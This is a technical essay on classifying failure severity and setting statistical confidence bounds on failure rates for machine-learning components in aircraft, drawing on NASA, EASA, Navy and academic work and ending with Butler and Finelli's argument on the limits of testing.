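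Weighting is a compromise in which the engineers allow a failure rate of 10⁻⁹/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the condition is catastrophic. The allowed rate is 10⁻⁸ when *q* is 10%. The major objective of 10⁻⁵ is then sufficient only if *q* is 10⁻⁴ or less, so the engineers would have to be at least 99.99% sure that the condition is not catastrophic. If they were 99.9% sure, the allowed rate would be ten times lower, and I doubt anyone can distinguish those two levels of confidence by judgement. Weighting also fails for requirements that are not numbers, because there is no DAL for a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a design either lets a single failure cause one or doesn't.

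The engineers could gather evidence by giving crews misleading guidance in a simulator and seeing who follows it. The number of crews they need depends on how often crews would crash if the condition were catastrophic. Suppose that half would crash in that case, and that every crew would cope if the condition were major. Each crew that copes then halves the odds of the catastrophic class, and eleven in a row reduce its probability from 10% to below 10⁻⁴. If only one crew in a hundred would crash, the same reduction would take about 700 crews in a row. The engineers couldn't ignore that risk, because one crash per hundred failures, at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, is still a hundred times the catastrophic objective.

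The safest policy is probably to start with the worse class and lower it only when evidence supports the change.

### How NASA's air-taxi assessment handled doubt

A NASA team followed much the same policy for a hypothetical electric air taxi. In *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility (UAM)*, Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022) worked through parts of an FHA to show newcomers how to do one. The aircraft has six to eight rotors, carries a pilot and up to four passengers, and takes off vertically before flying on wings. The example is about a new kind of aircraft and operation rather than a learned function, but the team also had to class failures with little experience to draw on.

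Losing radio contact with air traffic control is traditionally a major failure if nothing else complicates it, but the team raised it to hazardous. Pilots of conventional aircraft have established procedures for this situation, but none exist yet for dense air-taxi traffic, so the pilot would have more work and a poorer understanding of what is happening. The team also classed a failure to update the route as hazardous, for similar reasons. They keep such conditions at the higher class "unless and until sufficient basis exists to reduce this assignment". They did not put a probability on either class.

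They also needed a way to stop the worst case from growing without limit. In one of their scenarios, the pilot loses radio contact with a controller who is helping to avoid another aircraft. With incomplete information, the pilot turns the wrong way and the two aircraft nearly collide. The team treats a near collision as catastrophic, because only luck separates it from a real one. But they class the loss of radio contact as hazardous, because their rule counts only consequences that are one event away. Here the near collision is further away than that, since the pilot first has to lose track of the situation, then make a bad turn, and then come too close to the other aircraft.

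The rule leaves room for judgement, because engineers decide where one event ends and the next begins. For example, the team describes passengers leaving their seats and shifting the aircraft's balance as one event away from a loss of control, and classes this as "at least" hazardous. Another team could apply the same rule and class it as catastrophic.

Two entries in the NASA tables list both Hazardous and Catastrophic. One is for failing to keep people off a landing pad, and the other is for losing separation from other aircraft. Both entries are preliminary and cover functions that the team discovered while working through its scenarios. The team calls both hazards catastrophic in the accompanying discussion. Listing two classes is an honest way to record that the work is unfinished, but it is not a confidence interval, because the team did not calculate the range from data or attach a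 probability to it.

### Why learned functions are hard to classify

The severity of a wrong output often depends on whether the crew notices it. A failed display is obvious, but a learned model can return a wrong value that looks as plausible as a right one. Wasson and colleagues recommend that a full assessment cover cases where the operator recognises the hazard, cases where the operator does not, and any ambiguity between them. They leave this out of their own demonstration, though it may be the most important distinction in the row for a learned component.

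Severity also depends on how much people rely on the system. Dalla Corte's runway adviser has a major failure condition partly because the pilots are supposed to check its advice against other instruments. If the advice is right for months, they may check less often, and the same wrong output would then be more dangerous than when engineers classed it, even though the model hasn't changed. Some air-taxi designers want to simplify the controls so much that operators need far less training. Wasson and colleagues warn that the operator's role in an emergency is still unresolved for such designs. Engineers can't reasonably assume that operators will perform a recovery they were never taught.

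All copies of a frozen model share the same mistakes, so an unfamiliar runway marking could mislead every aircraft that arrives in the same hour. An analyst who considers one aircraft in the FHA might count on a controller to step in, but a controller who can rescue one aircraft may not be able to rescue six at once. The average failure rate per flight hour could be the same whether the failures happen together or hours apart, so a bound on that rate would not distinguish the two cases.

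New kinds of operation add further variation. In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues note that losing an unmanned aircraft on a disaster-response mission could be much more serious over a city than over countryside. They also point out that flying into severe weather has traditionally counted as human error, a matter for pilot qualification. If software is responsible for avoiding the weather, the same mistake becomes a design failure and belongs in the FHA.

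Mbaye and colleagues propose supporting the experts with computation. Analysts would first use language-processing software to search incident reports for relevant hazards, and filter the results themselves. They would then describe the aircraft's functions, operators and surroundings in a formal modelling language. Finally, they would simulate failures in many operating conditions, calculate measures of severity, and use these to classify the failures. If the design or mission changed, they could rerun the simulations. Mbaye and colleagues present this as a concept and do not test it on an aircraft. They acknowledge that simulations take considerable effort to build and validate, and that the results still reflect the analyst's assumptions.

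Such a simulation could produce a genuine confidence interval for the share of failures that end in a crash, but not for the severity class. Suppose that analysts simulate misleading guidance 1,000 times and 100 of the runs end in a crash. If they chose the runs to match conditions in service, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be roughly 8% to 12%. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, that gives a crash rate of about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The interval describes how often the failure has a catastrophic effect, while the definition of "catastrophic" stays fixed. It also doesn't account for errors in the simulator. If simulated pilots notice mistakes that real pilots miss, more runs will narrow the interval without correcting that error.

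### Does a learned function need a different class?

In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, US Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), writing in their own names, make two proposals for analysing learned functions, one for the FHA and one for the more detailed analysis of subsystems. They found that the severity of a failure does not change because the function is learned. They tried their ideas on a fictional system in which two robots deliver dangerous packages and a neural network recognises the recipient, and classed handing a package to the wrong person as catastrophic.

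The proposal therefore leaves the severity column unchanged and adds three columns to the FHA. In the first, engineers record which algorithm they will use and whether it qualifies as an "AI type". An algorithm qualifies if developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the cases it will meet. In the other two columns, engineers explain why conventional code would not be adequate and why the function has to act autonomously. For subsystems, the proposal adds questions about corrupted inputs and how well the training data represents conditions in service.

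The column on autonomy matters because engineers using MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard, combine a hazard's severity with the software's degree of control to decide how rigorously to develop and test the software. Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe requires the most rigor, including analysis of the code itself, which Nagy and Sivapragasam think is probably impossible for a learned function. If a person or a conventional system provides a sufficient check, the software can move to a lower category that doesn't require this analysis. EASA is stricter and bans lowering the DAL inside a learned component.

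In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf of A-P-T Research, a safety engineering company, go further and argue that the traditional risk rating, which combines severity and probability, does not work for learned components. One reason they give is that the probability of a misclassification is hard to determine, but that is not a problem with the severity. Another is that a misclassification can make a different hazard worse, but engineers already trace such effects in an FHA. They also describe AI outputs as nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different results, which is not true of the frozen models described earlier.

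Neither of these processes puts a confidence interval on the severity class, nor do EASA's guidance or the two NASA papers. To justify one, analysts would need a record of past classifications whose correct class later became known, so they could check how often the stated range contained it. Catastrophic failures are so rare that such a record would be hard to build. Several teams could classify the same failures independently, which would at least show how much they disagree, but teams with the same blind spot could agree on the wrong class.

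### A bound on how often the failure happens

Putting a bound on the failure rate is much more straightforward, because developers can compare it directly with the safety objective.

Suppose the developers show with 95% confidence that a component gives misleading guidance at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per flight hour. This rate meets the objective for a major condition but is 40 times too high for a hazardous one. If the engineers later conclude from a simulator study that the condition is hazardous, the design no longer complies, even though the bound is still correct.

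Severity could also determine the confidence level, for example 95% for major conditions and 99% for hazardous ones. The FAA has no such scale and prescribes no confidence level for component failure rates.

### Confidence in the whole safety claim

A bound can be correct and the safety claim still wrong if the test data came from the wrong airports or the engineers overlooked a failure condition. Researchers address this wider doubt in work on dependability cases, which are reasoned arguments, based on evidence and assumptions, that a system is reliable or safe enough. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes such a case as supporting a claim at a particular level of confidence, and argues for assessing that confidence quantitatively. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues)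 adds that much of the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so expert judgement will continue to play a part.

The more severe a failure condition is, the more confident an assessor needs to be that it meets its objective. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a condition meets its objective, and certain that its rate is no worse than 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. In the worst case, the expected rate is 99% of the objective plus 1% of 10⁻⁴. For a major condition this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, barely above the objective. For a catastrophic condition it is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the objective. The assessor would need to be about 99.999% confident for the remaining doubt to add only 10⁻⁹ to the expected rate.

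Confidence that high is very hard to get from an argument with many parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of an argument that a general-purpose AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. By the same arithmetic, 99.9% confidence would require about 99.986% in each. They expect confidence in a complete argument to be even harder to reach, although several independent arguments for the same claim might help.

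Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) present as an approach to justified confidence. It treats confidence in a claim separately from any probability inside the claim. If developers are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵, the 95% describes their argument for this claim about the aircraft. Developers can sometimes gain confidence by claiming less, since they might be unable to support 10⁻⁷ but have a strong case for 10⁻⁵.

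Aviation already requires more assurance for more severe failures, but it expresses that requirement through DALs and standards such as DO-178C rather than as a percentage. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of reliance on standards an indirect assessment. Such an assessment is less convincing for learned components because the industry's process standard for them was still unfinished when EASA last described it.

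Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain where much of the doubt about learned components comes from. Developers estimate a failure rate from samples, and the rate in service may differ because the samples do not represent the conditions the system will meet. A confidence interval covers the effect of having a limited number of samples. It does not cover gaps in the evidence, or a mistaken idea of how the system and its surroundings work. (Their paper also grades the "severity" of uncertainty, by which they mean how hard a judgement is to make and not how much harm a failure would do.)

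Burton and Herd give the example of a neural network that detects pedestrians for an automated vehicle. Nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian can look like, so developers can't be sure that their test images cover every kind. More images of the same kinds would narrow the confidence interval without testing the network on any kinds that are missing. Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the task, for instance by detecting every obstacle, human or not, or restricting where the vehicle operates. They also want developers to revise the safety argument as experience accumulates, and to restrict or withdraw the system if an assumption proves false. For the runway adviser, reports that pilots had followed bad advice without checking it would be a reason to reconsider the severity class, even if the model's error rate had not changed.

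## How is a confidence bound on failures calculated and written as a requirement?

The severity class sets a ceiling on how often the function may fail. The developers of a learned component then have to show, from a limited number of tests, that its failure rate is below that ceiling. The statistics are old and fairly simple. It is harder to ensure that the tests are independent and to compare a failure rate per image or output with a ceiling per flight or hour.

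### Failure probability and generalisation error

Safety engineers ask for a failure probability, while machine-learning developers usually estimate a generalisation error. Pai proves that the two are equal for a model that gives a yes-or-no answer, if developers score its mistakes correctly.

The failure probability weights each wrong answer by how often its input occurs in service. Suppose a sign detector misses 2% of signs by day, 10% at dusk and 30% at night. If 80% of its signs come by day, 15% at dusk and 5% at night, its failure probability is 1.6% + 1.5% + 1.5%, or 4.6%. For an operator who flies more at night, and sees 50% of signs by day, 30% at dusk and 20% at night, the same model's failure probability would be 10%.

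The generalisation error is the average loss over the inputs the model will meet, where the loss is a penalty for each answer. Under zero-one loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average of a set of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x), y)] = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\Pr(x) = \Pr(f(x) \neq y).$$

The equality does not hold for most other losses, such as squared error, so a requirement has to define what counts as a wrong answer before limiting how many are allowed.

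### From a test result to a bound

Developers can't test every input, so they can't calculate the failure probability *p* exactly. They can estimate it by testing *n* inputs and measuring the share *r* that the model gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far *r* is likely to be from *p*.

Each test result *X* is either 0 or 1. For any positive number *s*, the chance that the measured rate is too high by at least ε satisfies

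$$\Pr(r - p \geq \varepsilon) \leq e^{-sn\varepsilon}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{s(X-p)}\right]\right)^n.$$

The power of *n* appears because the tests are independent, so their expectations multiply. Hoeffding showed that the expectation in the brackets is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ for any quantity that stays between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most $e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$, which is smallest at *s* = 4ε, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same limit applies to a measured rate that is too low. Adding the two gives

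$$\Pr(|r - p| > \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the developers want this probability to be no more than δ, they can solve for the number of tests:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

δ describes the test and not the aircraft. With δ = 0.001, if the developers repeated the whole test many times with fresh inputs, at most about one repetition in a thousand would give a measured rate outside the margin.

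The required number of tests is much more sensitive to ε than to δ. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 tests. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises this to about 50,400, while halving ε instead raises it to about 105,600.

Hoeffding's formula works for any true error rate, so it allows for the most variable case, a model that is wrong half the time. A better model's results vary less, and an exact binomial bound takes this into account. If the developers count *k* errors in *n* tests, the upper limit is the highest true error rate at which the probability of *k* or fewer errors is at least δ/2. The other half of δ covers the chance that the true rate is below the lower limit. The table compares the two upper limits for 26,393 tests and δ = 0.001.

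| Errors found | Measured rate | Upper limit, Hoeffding | Upper limit, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,639 | 10% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| 264 | 1% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 1.2% | 0.03% |

At a measured rate of 10%, the exact method would need about 7,400 tests to give the same upper limit of 11.2%. Pai acknowledges that the Hoeffding sample size is pessimistic and suggests a Normal approximation as an alternative. The approximation works well at 10% but poorly when there are only a few errors, so the exact bound is the better choice for rare failures.

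Both methods assume that the developers fixed the model before anyone looked at the test results. If they try 100 models on the same test set and keep the best, its score may be partly luck. The simplest correction is to replace 2/δ in Hoeffding's formula with 200/δ, which raises the requirement from 26,393 tests to 42,383. For the same reason, the formula does not give a valid size for the training set, although Pai suggests using it for that. The training algorithm chose the model because it did well on the training data, and the formula has no term for how many other models the algorithm could have chosen.

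### Pai's braking system, worked through

In Pai's emergency braking example, the learned component's share of the safety objective is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The next step is to calculate how often the network may miss a No Entry sign in a single image.

The component's set of twelve images comes from an earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues, and the size of the set depends on the time available to detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react, and needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images.

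The component confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images contain a detection, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai treats the images as independent trials with the same miss probability, like twelve tosses of a biased coin. At a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the failure probability is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{12-i} \approx 5.0 \times 10^{-5}.$$

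Nearly all of this total comes from the first term, for exactly seven misses, which contributes 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The total is a quarter of what the objective allows. It depends strongly on the choice of six detections, as the same sum shows for the neighbouring thresholds.

| Detections needed to confirm | Misses that cause a failure | Failure probability at a miss rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 or more | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
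| 6 | 7 or more | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 6 or more | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

A threshold of five looks better here because the calculation covers only missed signs. That threshold would also make the component more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves these false alarms to future work and says that omitting them makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be.

Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five, using a different probability distribution that Pai considers poorly justified. With those values, the binomial sum is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective Pai uses.

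With a threshold of six, the tolerable miss rate is 12.4% of images, at which the failure probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the test limit at 10%, leaving 2.4 percentage points for sampling error. As a safety margin, he uses only half of that gap, so ε is 0.012. He picks δ = 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, although the two don't have to match, because δ limits misleading tests and the objective limits missing alerts. These values give the 26,393 independent samples. Using the whole gap would have required only 6,599.

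Pai writes the results as ten requirements, some of which state the same limit in two ways. They come down to the following.

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Learned component | Fails to confirm a sign with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation |
| Processing after the network | Confirms a sign at 6 or more detections in 12 images, and rejects it at 7 or more misses |
| Network, in service | Misses a sign in an image with a probability of at most 0.1 |
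| Network, in service | Has a generalisation error of at most 0.124 |
| Network, within one set of 12 images | Misses a share of at most 0.187 |
| Network, in testing | Misses at most 10% of the images that contain a sign |

Pai's proof shows that the network's miss probability equals its generalisation error, yet their limits are 0.1 and 0.124. The 0.124 probably limits the true rate and the 0.1 the measured rate. The limit of 0.187 is the expected share of misses in twelve images plus one standard deviation, which allows at most two misses. A network that misses exactly 10% of images would exceed this limit in about one in nine sets of twelve, so it can't be a strict limit on every set.

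Pai does not write out a requirement for the test itself, but his numbers are enough to write one. The developers would have to test the network on at least 26,393 independent images that represent the ODD, and find that it misses no more than 10% of them. They could then claim, with δ = 0.001, that the true miss rate is at most 11.2%.

### When the images are not independent

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light. If the paint has faded, the network may well miss the sign in all twelve. In the extreme case, the network either detects a sign in every image or misses it in every image. The extra images then don't reduce the component's failure probability, which equals the network's miss rate of 0.1, or 500 times the objective.

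A less extreme case would also break the requirement. Suppose 1% of signs are faded or partly hidden and the network misses them in every image, while it misses the others often enough to bring its average miss rate per image to 10%. The component then fails on at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the objective. Even if only one sign in 5,000 were like this, those signs alone would account for all the failures the objective allows. The average miss rate per image would hardly change, so a test that counts only images wouldn't reveal the problem.

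Pai acknowledges that the images come from a continuous video and are not independent, so they don't meet the binomial model's condition. He defends using the model because it only sets the requirements and is not used to verify them. Verification has to use realistic image sequences, in which errors can be correlated. He also argues that random behaviour lies between a component that is always right and one that is always wrong. In his view, the requirements meet the objective by construction, and any component verified against them will meet it too.

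The defence works if developers directly verify the first requirement, which covers the whole component. It doesn't work for the limits on single images, because a network could meet all of them and still fail far too often. The 10% figure is therefore best understood as a target for the people training the network.

Verifying the first requirement directly means counting sign encounters rather than images. If the component confirms every sign, the exact binomial bound requires about 38,000 independent encounters to support 2 × 10⁻⁴ with the same δ. Hoeffding's formula would require about 95 million, since its margin would have to be as small as the objective itself. These counts are for a minor failure condition, and the catastrophic objective of 10⁻⁹ would require far too many encounters to verify this way.

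The bound also holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same, so Pai wants the probability to apply only for as long as developers expect that mix to be stable.

### The exceedance rate

For models that predict a quantity, such as a position, Dalla Corte counts how often the error exceeds a safety threshold τ. He calls the resulting share the exceedance rate:

$$\text{ExR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\mathbf{1}\{|E_i| > \tau\}$$

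Here |*D*| is the number of samples in the dataset and *E*ᵢ is the error on sample *i*. This is zero-one loss again, where an output counts as wrong if it is off by more than τ, so the same bounds apply. The exceedance rate estimates the failure probability if the data represent the ODD, the recorded correct answers are accurate, conditions in service do not drift, and an error larger than τ amounts to a failure.

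The last condition matters in his own example, the helicopter runway adviser. He starts from a navigation standard for approaches that allows 0.3 nautical miles of error, divides by √2 in case the model is off in both directions at once, and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles. He converts this to 0.0033 degrees, about 370 metres in the north-south direction, and applies it to both latitude and longitude. At 140 knots, the helicopter covers about 720 metres in the ten seconds that the model predicts. A prediction could therefore be wrong by about half the distance flown without counting as a failure. Runways are usually well under 100 metres wide, so a model could have a very low exceedance rate and still be of little use for lining up with one.

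Dalla Corte sets a ceiling on the exceedance rate for each severity class. He subtracts ε, the generalisation bound, from the stated percentage so that the true rate should also be below that percentage. He requires δ to be no more than 0.0001 for every class, and accepts any valid method of calculating ε. The last column of the table shows what each ceiling would allow if a model produced one output a second.

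| Severity class | Safety objective, per flight hour | Ceiling on measured exceedances | Ceiling in weak regions of the ODD | Exceedances allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 10% − ε | 15% | 360 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 5% − ε | 7.5% | 180 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3% − ε | 4.5% | 108 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1% − ε | 1.5% | 36 |

The thesis suggests Hoeffding's inequality as a suitable way to find ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, it requires

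$$n \geq \frac{\ln(20{,}000)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 49{,}518$$

independent samples. The runway adviser, whose misleading guidance is a major failure condition, would pass if no more than 4% of them exceeded the tolerance. With the exact binomial bound, about 6,900 samples would support the same claim. The difference is even greater for the catastrophic ceiling. There, an ε of 0.01 uses up the whole 1%, so none of the 49,518 samples could exceed the tolerance. The exact bound would support the claim after only 986 samples without an exceedance.

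These counts assume independent samples, but inputs from the same recorded flight are not all independent. Each input to the runway adviser covers twelve seconds of data and shares almost all of it with the next input. At five inputs a second, an hour of recorded approaches might contain 18,000 inputs but far fewer independent ones.

The ceilings for weak regions are needed because an average can hide a dangerous part of the ODD. Developers divide the ODD into bins, such as night flights with visibility below one kilometre, and treat a bin as critical if it has a high exceedance rate or a small share of the data. If a critical bin exceeds its ceiling, the applicant has to exclude that bin from the ODD or go back to development.

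Dalla Corte does not subtract ε from these ceilings. He says they are meant to find weak regions, not to guarantee the overall rate, and he worries that adding samples to rare bins would make the dataset less representative. But chance affects the measured rate most in rare bins. In his illustration, the worst bin has 96 samples. If five of them exceeded the tolerance, the measured rate would be 5.2%, below the 7.5% allowed for a major failure, but the 95% upper limit would be about 11%. Developers could collect more samples for rare bins without distorting the overall estimate if they weight each bin by how often it occurs in service.

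### From outputs to flight hours

A ceiling of 1% is loose compared with the catastrophic safety objective. At one output a second, a model at the ceiling exceeds its tolerance 36 times an hour, while the objective allows one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The ceilings also change much less with severity, becoming only ten times stricter from minor to catastrophic while the safety objective becomes a million times stricter.

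Dalla Corte considers the ceilings ambitious for current models but achievable, and relies on the architecture around the component to supply the rest.

This is reasonable, since a single bad output need not cause the whole system to fail. But it doesn't specify how much protection the architecture must provide. If engineers can't convert 5% of outputs into a rate per flight hour, they can't tell how many of the bad outputs a monitor would have to catch.

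Dalla Corte outlines such a conversion, but only as a direction for future work, because it depends on assumptions he calls strong. It starts from the exceedance probability *p* and the number of outputs per hour, *N*, and assumes the outputs are independent. The result depends on what it takes for bad outputs to cause a failure. The examples below use *p* = 0.01 and one output per second, so *N* = 3,600.

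| What causes the failure | His formula for the probability per flight hour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single exceedance | $1-(1-p)^N$ | Practically 1 |
| *k* exceedances in a row | $\frac{N}{k}\,p^k$ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for six in a row |
| At least *m* exceedances within a window of outputs | About *N* times the binomial probability for one window | 7 × 10⁻⁷ for six in a window of ten |

The same model goes from certain failure to meeting the catastrophic objective if the system can tolerate five bad outputs in a row. Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that exceedances are independent. If each exceedance instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, while the overall rate stayed at 1%, there would be about 3.6 runs of exceedances an hour. Of these, 59% would last at least six outputs, so the failure would happen about twice an hour. Dalla Corte lists runs of errors among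 the uncertainties of his runway adviser.

The formula for consecutive exceedances also underestimates the risk, even if the outputs are independent. It divides the hour into separate blocks of *k* outputs, but a run can begin at any output. Counting every starting point gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ for six in a row, which no longer meets the objective.

Finally, he adds an allowance, ε, for the generalisation gap after the conversion. Adding ε to *p* before the conversion would be safer, because the conversion magnifies any increase in *p*. If *p* rises from 1% to 2%, the probability of six exceedances in a row is multiplied by 64.

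He also questions whether objectives designed for random hardware failures suit AI, and suggests that new ones may be necessary. Pai avoids converting outputs to hours by counting encounters with signs, which average two per flight. That approach is better where a function responds to distinct events. It is harder to apply to a model that gives continuous guidance, because it isn't obvious where one event ends and the next begins.

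### Estimating the rate in other ways

Pai and Dalla Corte both start with a safety requirement and work down to the model, whereas earlier researchers started with a trained model and estimated its reliability. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, defined the same failure probability for classifiers and called it the probability of misclassification per random input.

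They divide the range of inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. For each cell they estimate two numbers: how often inputs from it occur in service, and how often the model misclassifies slightly varied inputs within it. They multiply the two and add up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where Opᵢ is the probability of an input from cell *i* and λᵢ is the model's error rate there. They also combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper confidence bound on λ, assuming that they are independent and that λ is roughly Normally distributed.

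In Dong and colleagues' simplest example, with two-dimensional points and 62,500 cells, the estimated failure probability was 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper bound was 0.4899%. The model's error rate on ordinary test data was 1.8%, almost four times the bound. They attribute the difference to the model's robustness to small changes in its inputs. It may also arise because they label cells that contain no data with the model's own most common prediction there, so a cell in which the model is consistently wrong would count as correct.

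The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of input values, so the full method can't cover images. For images, Dong and colleagues compress each one to a few features, estimate how often different features occur, and test only a random selection of regions around known images. They tried this on object detectors for a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) is closer to current aviation practice. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing autonomous cargo aircraft, and Moss was at Stanford University. In their hazard assessment, they classify a failure to detect the runway as major and allow at most 10⁻⁴ such failures per approach. They estimate the detector's failure probability in simulation, using an algorithm that fits a simpler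 model of where the detector fails and concentrates on the conditions where failures are most informative.

The paper's example varied only the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and stopped the algorithm early, after 33 iterations. The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit. The paper suggests that the applicant could switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, or improve the model in the regions where it fails. If the applicant improves the model, developers should learn the general character of the failures but not see the test images, so that they can't train the model to pass the test.

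Durand and colleagues give a single estimate without a confidence bound. They also average over individual positions on the approach, while the requirement is for a whole approach, which includes many positions.

Durand and colleagues' real test data consists of 3,488 images from only nine flights. At δ = 0.001, the Hoeffding margin would be about 3.3 percentage points if the images were independent, but 65 percentage points if each flight counted as a single observation. No landing has images in both the training and test sets, which prevents the model from being tested on scenes it has already learned but doesn't make the images within the test set independent of each other.

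The four methods differ mainly in what they count and how they allow for chance.

| Method | What the probability refers to | How inputs are weighted | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A random input | By an estimate of how often each occurs | Normal approximation, 97.5% in the examples |
| Durand and colleagues | A position on the approach, compared with a limit per approach | By assumed distributions of flight conditions | None |
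| Pai | An image, and then a taxi operation | By drawing test data from the ODD | Hoeffding, δ = 0.001 |
| Dalla Corte | An output | By drawing test data from the ODD | Any valid method, δ = 0.0001 |

Pai cites a 2024 paper by Scheerer and colleagues that derives lower bounds on a trained neural network's reliability from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to guarantee how often a model's answers are right. Pai plans to extend his own method to false alarms, to models with more than two possible answers, and to Bayesian estimates, which would combine test results with prior knowledge. Pai's method could set the limit that a network must meet, and a reliability model could estimate whether the trained network meets it. Developers would still need an estimate in the same unit as the limit, from data in which errors are as correlated as they will be in service.

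## Can testing justify a bound for a catastrophic failure?

Anyone who wants EASA to accept a learned component whose failure would be catastrophic will need a way to show that it meets the safety objective of about 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Even a test with no failures would have to run for a very long time to show this.

### Testing without a single failure

Suppose a component fails in any given hour with probability *p*, independently of the other hours. The probability that it gets through *n* hours without failing is

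$$(1-p)^n \leq e^{-pn}.$$

The developers want a test that a component this bad would pass with a probability of at most δ. Setting $e^{-pn} \leq \delta$ and solving for *n* gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the developers need roughly 3/*p* failure-free hours.

| Severity class | Safety objective, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
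|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | Less than a day |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure while testing for the catastrophic bound would raise the required test time from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion. If the developers retrained the model to correct the failure, they would have a different model, and strictly speaking the count of hours would start again from zero.

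Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used to size his test, would be far worse here. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻³, it requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2000)}{2 \times 10^{-18}} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{18}$$

samples. At ten samples a second, that would take 12 billion years. The zero-failure rule needs about 6.9 × 10⁹ samples for the same δ. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a model that is wrong half the time, so its sample size grows with 1/ε². The zero-failure rule uses the fact that failures are rare, and its sample size grows only with 1/*p*.

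### Butler and Finelli's case against testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made the best-known argument that tests cannot establish such rates. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The average time to failure is then 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running ten copies should expect to wait 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

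A single failure is also weak evidence. Butler and Finelli calculated that a test must continue until the third failure to keep the chance of rejecting a good system at 5% and the chance of accepting one ten times worse small. That takes 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system running at once.

They then considered whether developers could save time by correcting faults and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, developers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target if this trend continued. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the last.

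Butler and Finelli worked out an exception to this argument. Testing takes much less time if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it quickly. With one input an hour and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait falls to 32 years, and with one input a month it falls to 16 days. They dismissed this exception for flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second.

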